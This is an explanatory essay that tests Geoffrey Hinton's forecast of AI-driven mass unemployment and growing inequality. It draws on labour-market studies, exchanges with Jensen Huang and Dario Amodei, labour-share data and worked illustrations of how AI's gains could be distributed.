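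Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces can be worse for workers than automation that is much cheaper, because it displaces just as many of them but adds very little to national income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies and mention automated customer service as an example, which fits Hinton's example of call centres. But AI is getting cheaper so quickly that it may not remain in this category for long.

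The model does not guarantee that new tasks will make up for displacement. New jobs have always come along, but not always at the same rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly made up for displacement in the United States in the four decades after 1947. In the three decades after 1987, displacement sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly.

### Why Hinton thinks AI is different

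Hinton told Bartlett that cash machines didn't put many bank tellers out of work, because the tellers moved on to more interesting things. But he thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which dig ditches so much better than people that nobody can make a living digging by hand. Those machines made physical strength nearly worthless, and he expects AI to do the same to "mundane intellectual labor". If it can do all such work, he asked, "what new jobs is it going to create?"

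Hinton's argument can hold even if new tasks appear that nobody can predict today, just as nobody in 1900 could have predicted web design. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a sufficiently general AI could take on many new tasks as soon as anyone thought of them. A power loom could weave but could not keep the accounts of the growing cotton mill, so the mill hired clerks, whereas AI can do both the old office work and much of the work that replaces it.

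AI agents can already do a lot of the work that companies pay people to do. As of late 2026, they work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 Hinton said you would have to be "very skilled" to have a job that AI couldn't do, but skill now seems to protect workers less than he suggested, at least for work on a computer.

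This bears out much of what Hinton told CNN in December 2025, when he forecast that AI would gain the ability to replace "many other jobs" in 2026, beyond those in call centres (Ma, 2025). He said that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that software projects would eventually need very few people. At that pace, AI would go from completing tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month in about two and a half years, and progress in 2026 has been faster. But Hinton was forecasting what AI would be able to do, and employers who have software that could replace their staff may still not use it for that, or not yet.

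Economists often cite comparative advantage as a reason people will still have work even if AI is better than them at everything. Computing power is limited, they argue, so companies will use it where it is worth most and leave the rest to people. This is a good argument that some work will remain, but it doesn't establish what that work will pay. If software can do a bookkeeper's job for a dollar an hour, few employers will offer a human bookkeeper much more. Hinton could therefore be right that most people will get poorer, even if they still have work.

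Another objection is that not all work is office work. Hinton's argument is about intellectual labour, and AI agents do not yet fix pipes or lift patients out of bed. People may also insist on a human for some things, such as teaching small children. AI still makes confident mistakes too, so somebody has to check its work and take responsibility for it, as Hinton's niece still does. All of this should keep many people employed for years, but millions of former office workers will be competing for the same jobs.

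Speed probably matters most, because unemployment rises if AI displaces workers faster than new work appears. The radiology forecast was wrong partly because hospitals changed more slowly than the software. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an estimate by Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, that AI could displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over the next decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year, compared with the roughly 20 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. The labour market could probably absorb it, though not painlessly. Displacing all 15 million within two years would be much closer to what Hinton has in mind.

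### Jensen Huang's replies

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known industry critic of forecasts like Hinton's. "People talk about AI reducing jobs. Complete nonsense," he told Bloomberg in June 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*). He said companies were hiring more software engineers because AI agents made each one more productive. He was responding to a general worry, not to Hinton in particular.

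Huang explained his reasoning in July at an event for start-up founders. He said that a job has a purpose, which involves many tasks, and that AI can automate the tasks while the purpose remains. He gave radiology as an example, explaining that hospitals have a huge backlog of patients. He said software is similar because companies have a backlog of ideas.

Huang and Hinton now agree about radiology. Faster readings mean more scans, and hospitals still need the radiologists. They disagree about how many other jobs are like this, especially software engineering, where Huang expects more hiring and Hinton expects very few people to be needed. Huang's distinction between tasks and purposes doesn't settle the disagreement, because the purpose of the niece's job is to resolve complaints, and a fifth of the staff could still do that. Huang's argument depends on employers having a backlog of work,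 which not all of them do.

"Complete nonsense" is also stronger than Huang's own view. In January 2026 he admitted that some jobs would disappear. He has said that AI created more than half a million jobs in a couple of years, according to The National (2026), but the net effect also depends on how many jobs were lost. He has also predicted that AI will lead to a four-day week, as Fortune reported. This could help preserve jobs, because if everyone works a fifth fewer hours, an employer needs 25% more people for the same total hours. But employers decide whether to share out the work that way, and they may prefer to keep fewer people on full hours.

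Huang thinks many executives who connect their layoffs with AI are being "too lazy" (the phrase is from the headline of Schwartz, 2026, *I think the narrative that connects AI to job loss*) and that AI is a convenient excuse. He may well be right about some of them, since "we are adopting AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people". In that case, layoff announcements exaggerate the effect of AI. Amazon seems to have done the opposite. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the October 2025 layoffs to "culture" and not AI, although he had written to staff in June that AI would make the corporate workforce smaller. Executives' stated reasons for layoffs are therefore poor evidence in either direction.

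In September 2026, Huang criticised Hinton by name at some length when Ezra Klein asked him on a New York Times podcast about Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI destroys society. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang called the estimate irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as an earlier prediction that had proved wrong. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also argued alarmism could put young people off college by making them fear there will be no jobs for them.

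Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, Constantin reported. In late November he answered Huang again, saying that researchers who believe AI threatens humanity would be irresponsible to keep quiet, according to Sina.

In this November "exchange," the two men replied to each other through interviewers, weeks apart, rather than debating directly, and their subject was human extinction. Employment came up only in Huang's remarks about radiologists and students. Anyone who cites the dispute as a clash over mass unemployment is combining it with things Huang said to other people earlier in the year.

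### Dario Amodei's warning

Others in the industry share Hinton's view on jobs, though they weren't replying to him. Bill Gates has said that humans may soon not be needed "for most things", and Elon Musk expects that within 20 years most people won't have to work at all. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% in one to five years.

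Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei has since retreated from this and now says automation may expand what people are responsible for. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once said that even chief executives could lose their jobs to AI, said in May 2026 that there would be no global "jobs apocalypse". Both the warnings and the retreats are hard to judge, because a company that sells AI benefits if employers believe it can do their staff's work, but suffers if voters and politicians believe the same. Huang has a similar conflict of interest, because Nvidia's chips run much of the AI software.

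Amodei's original forecast is easier to check than Hinton's because it has a number and a date. His range runs from May 2026, when unemployment was far below 20%, to May 2030.

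## What employment data show so far

The mass unemployment that Hinton forecast has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. It was slightly higher, at 4.3%, in the government figures announced on 5 September 2025, the day Hinton's interview most likely appeared. The latest British rate is 4.6%, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*. For comparison, US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, after the financial crisis, and nearly 15% in April 2020.

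Several studies suggest that employers have cut back on hiring young people for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how large the effect is and whether AI is the cause.

### Low unemployment and weak hiring

US statisticians generally count people as unemployed only if they have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force, which can make the unemployment rate fall. This happened in November, when the labour force shrank by 178,000 and the number of jobs fell by 6,000.

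The labour force has shrunk by about a million people in a year, but that cannot be hiding mass unemployment. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) counts 6.9 million unemployed Americans, and adding the million who left the labour force would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Some of them probably retired or left the country. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker as saying that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

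Weak hiring is harder to see in the national unemployment rate. A health service that needs fewer people to answer complaints, as in Hinton's story about his niece, can shrink the team by not replacing people who leave. This hurts the people it would have hired, many of them young, who are too few to affect the national rate much. If recent graduates made up 3% of the labour force and their unemployment rate doubled from 7% to 14%, the national rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

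Young American graduates have in fact had higher unemployment than workers as a whole since 2022, which used to be uncommon, according to New York Fed data in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?*

Weak hiring can have causes other than AI. Britain's employment rate rose slightly over the past year, to 75.4%, while vacancies fell to about 690,000. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, reports that around a million young people are not in work, education or training, and that hospitality and retail have lost 140,000 jobs in a year. AI is unlikely to explain most of the losses in hospitality, because chatbots can't do physical work such as waiting tables. The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) cites higher labour costs as one reason small businesses are advertising fewer jobs.

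### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists usually look for an effect of AI by comparing occupations with different levels of AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In the best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure and measure how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

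The data show no evidence of widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of exposed young workers is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

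Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so the figure is not a count of jobs lost to AI. Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken more exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse because nobody will hire her as a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

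Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to weaker hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell in exposed occupations, whereas mass dismissals would have raised it. The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. This pattern fits Hinton's argument quite well, but the scale is much smaller than he forecast.

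Other causes could produce a similar gap. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Google economists blamed interest rates, and that other critics blamed excessive hiring by technology companies, remote work or distortions left over from the pandemic. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with adjustments for several of these explanations:

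| Adjustment | Gap in job growth for ages 22–25, most exposed fifth against least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates appear to explain almost none of the gap, which has kept growing long after rates peaked. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office work. Overhiring by technology companies is a weaker explanation, because the gap is much the same when either those companies or computer occupations are excluded.

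Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for degrees halves the gap, but nobody knows whether that adjustment is right. It removes part of AI's own effect if AI is especially good at the things people learn at university. But if the pandemic left recent graduates worse prepared, the adjustment correctly removes a difference that has nothing to do with AI.

The pandemic also makes it difficult to choose a starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and have since lost about 30. A return to normal would account for only the first 13 or so points of that loss, up to late 2022. The other 17 or so put exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position.

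The most serious problem is that the gap is far smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. Some version of the gap is probably real, since SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to other American and British research that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers. But 19% may be much too high for the United States as a whole.

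### Evidence of little or no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but that the change began before AI was in wide use. It also found no relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The lab's June 2026 update reached the same conclusion and compared the pattern with the spread of computers and the internet, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

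This method would detect a collapse in the number of accountants, but it would easily miss accounting firms keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer graduates. Yale's results are therefore compatible with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also found little change among workers as a whole.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

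McCrory's employer benefits if the public believes that AI is harmless to jobs, but his findings are awkward for Amodei, who in June renewed warnings he had softened, suggesting that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. A more technical weakness is that surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. Graduates who have never had a job belong to no occupation, so a comparison of this kind can miss the people whom companies have stopped hiring.

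McCrory also points out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any job in the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. But an employer may need far fewer people even if humans still do some of the tasks, as with Hinton's niece.

The best evidence from outside the United States and Britain comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged it, with the other workers. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their total working time, whereas Hinton's niece saved 80% of the time she spent on each letter.

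The Danish data run only to 2024, before AI agents could do much, and mostly cover people who already had jobs. Comparing users with non-users also has a drawback that Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise about research on companies that adopt AI. Those companies differ from the rest in other ways, and their success may lead to job losses elsewhere.

Employers have reported few AI layoffs. In August 2025 the New York Fed surveyed businesses in its region, and Ma notes that those using AI were much more likely to retrain workers than to fire them. About 1% of service firms had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, though about 13% expected to in the next six. The survey is more than a year old, covers one part of the country and relies on managers to know and admit why they dismissed people.

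Workers' reports give a higher but still modest figure. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If 3% holds for the whole workforce, about five million people have lost jobs to AI, or nearly 1.5 million a year. That would be close to the pace Briggs forecasts for the next decade, which the labour market could probably absorb. But the 3% is fewer than 40 people in the sample, and workers may be wrong about why they lost their jobs. The figure also leaves out any people AI has kept from getting a first job.

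AI could also hold down pay instead of reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable employment effect in occupations with heavy Claude use, but estimated that real wage growth there was 6.7% lower after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a change in employment but hardly any in base pay. Edlich and Slok's estimated slowdown is also largest for service workers and the lowest-paid, which is odd because people mainly use AI for office work. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises may explain some of the slowdown.

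### The class of 2026

Two September 2026 studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before the new AI tools arrived. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

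Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no jump in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

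Both results could be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates in every subject. If a quarter of graduates had studied the most exposed subjects and only their employment fell, by 5 percentage points, employment for the whole group would fall by 1.25 points, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who take worse jobs also lose earnings without becoming unemployed. Fairlie and Wu do test exposure by occupation, but they find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 is linked to the availability of remote work instead.

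*Graduating into Disruption* also has difficulty separating AI's effect from other causes. It measures graduates' exposure to AI by the subject they studied, which avoids counting them as unexposed just because they failed to find exposed work. But the end of the technology hiring boom would have hurt computing graduates even without ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates, and notes that in 2017 they were more likely than they are now to be in jobs that don't require a degree.

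The autumn studies make it more believable that some graduates are worse off, but they do not show that AI is the main reason. They provide no evidence of mass unemployment, even in the group most researchers expect AI to hurt first.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements make AI's effect look larger. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed nearly half to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss about five million people in an ordinary quarter, so even if AI caused all of those roughly 40,000 layoffs, it would account for less than 1% of the total.

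Many employers' claims that AI caused their job cuts may not be true. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, and it suspected some of presenting ordinary cuts as a technological advance. The firm noted that employers had cited AI for about 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, under 5% of all the cuts they announced.

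Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing many workers, output per worker should be growing faster, and it saw little sign of this. That argument has become weaker. According to Particle.news, the economist Jason Furman estimates that growth in US output per hour has picked up to about 2.8% a year since 2023, which may partly reflect AI. Productivity would grow faster if AI were replacing workers, but also if it were helping the same staff produce more.

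Executives can also understate AI's role, as Amazon may have done when it blamed "culture". Records of job losses are more useful than press releases. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which people file after losing work, whatever reason the employer gives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this research as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among Californians with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI. If other states show the same pattern, there will be evidence of increased layoffs as well as weaker hiring.

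### What would count for or against Hinton

Hinton gave the Financial Times no date or unemployment rate for his forecast, so anyone testing it has to choose both. A US rate above 10% for a year or more would be "massive" by most people's standards, but it would support Hinton only if AI, rather than something else such as a deep recession, had caused it. The clearest sign that AI was the cause would be companies selling more with far fewer workers, while the people they laid off stayed out of work for a long time.

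An early sign of mass unemployment would be that experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI start losing jobs faster than other experienced workers, and that fewer of them find new ones. So far Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no gap among experienced workers comparable to the one among young workers. If the gap widened only among young workers, that would support Hinton's claim that companies need fewer people for some jobs. It would be much weaker evidence of mass unemployment, because many of those young people find other work.

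The strongest evidence against him would be several years of low unemployment after most large companies were routinely using AI agents. The past 15 months don't come close to that. Most of the studies end in the summer of 2026 or earlier, and agents that can finish a day's software work are very new. A company has to buy them, connect them to its records, learn which mistakes they make and reorganise its staff before it can do without many of its workers. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year when AI use at work was widespread enough to have a detectable effect on graduates.

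Hinton can point to this delay to explain why little has happened yet, but slow adoption also makes mass unemployment less likely, because workers have more time to retrain, move or retire. The data are strong evidence against him if he expected companies to replace workers within a year or so of his remark, but very little evidence either way if he meant ten years.

McCrory's expectation of no noticeable rise because of AI will be easier to check, since it runs only to July 2027. A sharp rise among experienced office workers before then would count against this expectation and make Hinton's forecast much more believable.

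## Whether the gains would go to a few and leave most people poorer

American workers' share of national income fell to its lowest level on record in 2026, while unemployment stayed near 4%. Hinton's prediction about incomes could therefore come true even without mass unemployment.

Hinton predicts higher profits, a few people getting much richer and most people getting poorer. These forecasts have to be tested separately, because the first two could come true without the third. The economists who have worked on these questions were not replying to Hinton, and some wrote years before his remark.

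### How far the labour share would have to fall

Suppose that national income is 100 and the labour share is 60%, and that AI then raises national income to 150, after inflation. What workers get depends on what happens to their share:

| | National income | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After AI, mild fall | 150 | 45% | 67.5 | 82.5 |
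| After AI, break-even | 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| After AI, steep fall | 150 | 35% | 52.5 | 97.5 |

If national income grows from 100 to 150 and workers originally received 60, they break even when the labour share falls to 40%. If the share falls only to 45%, workers' income rises by 12.5%, while owners' income more than doubles. If it falls to 35%, workers' income drops by 12.5% even though the economy has grown by half.

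Workers as a group lose money only if the labour share of national income falls by a larger factor than income grows, so the more productive AI is, the further the share has to fall. If AI tripled national income, workers would break even if their share fell from 60% to 20%. Hinton expects AI to be enormously productive, which makes the higher profits he forecasts more likely but the poverty less likely.

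A small gain gives workers much less protection. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), values the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. Even if employers turned all of that time into extra income, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 58% would cancel the workers' gain.

Total wages can also rise while most workers lose. Suppose the best-paid tenth of workers earned 12 of the original 60 and now earn 22.5 of the 67.5 in the table's second row. The other nine tenths' total wages would then fall from 48 to 45. So Hinton could still be right about "most people" even if the labour share is above the break-even point.

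### When machines lower the labour share

Whether more machines raise or lower the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily companies switch from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise by 10% relative to equipment costs and companies respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. (The elasticity of demand is a different quantity, because it describes customers.)

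When the elasticity is below 1, adding machines reduces what each one earns so much that their owners end up with a smaller share of income. For example, a workshop with two carpenters and ten hammers gains almost nothing from an eleventh hammer but would pay a lot for a third carpenter. When the elasticity is above 1, the earnings of each machine fall slowly as machines multiply, so the owners' share grows.

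Suppose the elasticity, *σ*, is constant, and companies pay for workers and machines according to what each adds to output. If capital per worker becomes *k* times as large, owners' income relative to wages changes by a factor of *k*^(1 − 1/*σ*). With a labour share of 60% to begin with and four times as much capital per worker, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | New labour share | Pay per worker |
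|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | rises |
| 1 | 60% | rises |
| 2 | 43% | rises |
| Infinite (machines can replace workers completely) | 27% | unchanged |

Pay doesn't fall in any of these cases. If the technology stays the same, adding machines either makes each worker more productive or, in the last row, makes no difference to the worker. Capital accumulation can therefore explain growing inequality, but it can't by itself explain falling wages.

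Wages can fall when machines take over tasks that used to need people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this displacement makes workers as a group poorer only if it outweighs what they gain from cheaper production and new tasks. Displacement would have to happen on a very large scale for Hinton to be right about poverty, but much less would be enough for him to be right about inequality.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found quite robustly that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. If that remained true, investing in AI would tend to raise labour's share of income. But the studies date from 1961 to 2017, when no machine could do an office worker's job more or less by itself, so they are weak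 evidence about machines that can.

### The labour share today

The labour share in American businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that this is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000.

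Another measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits. By that measure, workers received 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

Profits, by contrast, have risen. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9% between the first and second quarters, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that they were a record share of income in the third. In *Labour's share* (2026), the Marxist economist Michael Roberts puts them at 19.4% of national income, the highest since the 1940s.

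So profits are already rising much as Hinton forecast, but most of the fall in the labour share happened before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least 7 points of the 11-point fall since 2000 therefore came well before ChatGPT appeared, and AI could be responsible for a few points at most.

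AI's actual contribution is probably smaller. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the fall in labour's share of income had been particularly steep over the past year, which fits the spread of AI. But EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that he also attributed part of the decline to changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. For the rest, he listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026).

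AI may also be raising profits without replacing workers. When a cloud company buys Nvidia chips for a data centre, Nvidia records its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. A building boom therefore raises total profits for a time even if AI replaces no workers, and some of those profits will disappear if the boom ends.

American workers have not, on average, become poorer over the whole period. The fall in labor's share of output from 63.9% to 52.8% means output had to grow by 21% to keep total pay where it was. Output per person has grown by roughly 40% since 2000, after inflation, so average pay has gone up. But gains to the best-paid raise the average, and many workers gained much less than the average.

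The latest figures are worse. Workers' share of output fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second. Output would have had to grow by 1.7% in three months, or about 7% a year, to keep total pay from falling relative to the prices of what businesses produce. Growth that fast is very rare, so total pay probably did fall by that measure. This is only one quarter, and the agency often revises its figures, but several years like it would leave most workers poorer even with full employment.

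### Who owns the capital

The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances found that the wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth, and the poorer half hold about 2%. Barr's own rough estimate is that the 400 richest people's share has grown from 3% in 2022 to about 4%.

Stock ownership is even more concentrated. According to EconoTimes, the 40% of households between the median and the top 10% own only 17% of publicly traded stocks by value. Trammell and Patel note that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt.

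Pension funds and small savers do own shares, though, and it is worth working out how much this would help them. Suppose the ownership of all capital in the illustrative economy resembles the ownership of American stocks, with 1% for the poorer half of households, 17% for the next 40%, and 82% for the richest tenth. Suppose also that these groups earn 20%, 45% and 35% of all wages. (The wage figures are invented, but not wildly unrealistic.) Their total incomes are then:

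| Households | Before AI | After AI, labour share 45% | After AI, labour share 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 12.4 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Next 40% | 33.8 | 44.4 | 40.2 |
| Richest tenth | 53.8 | 91.3 | 98.3 |

Investment gains can more than make up for small savers' lost wages. In the last column, wages have fallen by an eighth, but the next 40% of households are still 19% better off. Only the poorer half lose, by about 7%. On these assumptions, even a steep fall in the labour share would leave about half of households poorer, slightly short of "most".

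But the average for the next 40% combines households with very different holdings. One near the top of that group may have a large retirement account, while one just above the median for all households has very little in shares. The median household has $215,000 of wealth, and many households like it hold most of that in their home. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is about the worst asset to own in an automated economy, because it contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy.

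Suppose a household like this earns $80,000 a year and has $40,000 in shares. It gains $2,000 a year if the return on its shares doubles from 5% to 10%, but loses $10,000 a year if its pay falls by an eighth. If enough households were in that position, Hinton would be right that most people would become poorer.

The Federal Reserve's survey also leaves out the value of traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income, so it understates what many workers own. But this does little to support the objection, because a retired teacher with a fixed pension generally gets the same payment even if her pension fund's shares double.

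### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

AI could make pay more equal. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual and routine work, whereas AI can do many of the tasks of well-paid workers such as lawyers, accountants and programmers. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), uses data on individual households and a model in which companies choose how much AI to adopt. It finds that AI may narrow wage gaps but widen wealth gaps, because well-paid people also own more of the capital whose returns rise.

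Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 a year and has $1 million in shares that return 5%, while a cleaner earns $40,000 and owns no shares. AI then cuts the lawyer's pay by a fifth and doubles the return on shares. The lawyer's pay falls from five times the cleaner's to four times, but the lawyer's total income rises from $250,000 to $260,000, while the cleaner's stays the same. A young lawyer with the same salary but no savings would lose $40,000 a year.

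Rockall and colleagues find a particularly strong effect on wealth because companies save most by replacing expensive workers. High pay gives companies a reason to adopt AI faster, and the savings go to shareholders. This supports Hinton's claim that a few people would get richer, but it also suggests that many of the workers who lose out would be well paid.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about automation in general. In simpler models, investors respond to high returns by investing more until returns fall back to normal, so workers eventually receive most of the benefit of new technology. In the paper's model, returns stay higher, owners keep part of the benefit permanently, and wages at the bottom are more likely to stagnate. Stagnant wages would leave workers further behind the rich, though not poorer than before.

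Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz are more open to the possibility that workers become poorer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), they describe two ways AI can increase inequality. Innovators may collect more than their inventions cost them, for example because they have a monopoly, and AI may change the market value of labour and other resources. They also consider a more distant danger, that demand from machines could drive up the price of land and energy until people who live on wages can no longer afford them, even without a pay cut.

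Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that when a technology raises total income, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. With a labour share of 35% in the illustrative economy, owners gain 57.5 and workers lose 7.5, so owners could make up the whole loss and still be 50 better off. The poverty that Hinton forecasts is therefore avoidable if AI is as productive as he expects, but companies have no commercial reason to compensate workers.

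### Who would keep the profits

Competition could give much of the gain to customers, as in the example of the two call-centre companies. It could also hold down AI developers' prices, because if several of them sell equally good AI, none can charge much more than its costs. Barr described two possible outcomes without predicting either, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). In the good one, AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", rather like the internet, and in the bad one, a few winning companies and their investors take most of the gains.

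Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, including people who have lost their jobs, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost income. If AI halves the price of things that make up a tenth of a family's spending, the family saves about 5% of its spending, whereas a parent losing a job may halve its income. Poorer families also spend much of their money on rent, which AI is unlikely to make much cheaper soon. Competition is therefore a stronger reason to doubt Hinton's forecast of huge profits than to doubt that the people he was worried about will be worse off.

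AI developers are a good test of whether AI profits stay with the companies that make the technology. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the loss at $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and attributes the change largely to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing in the future, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

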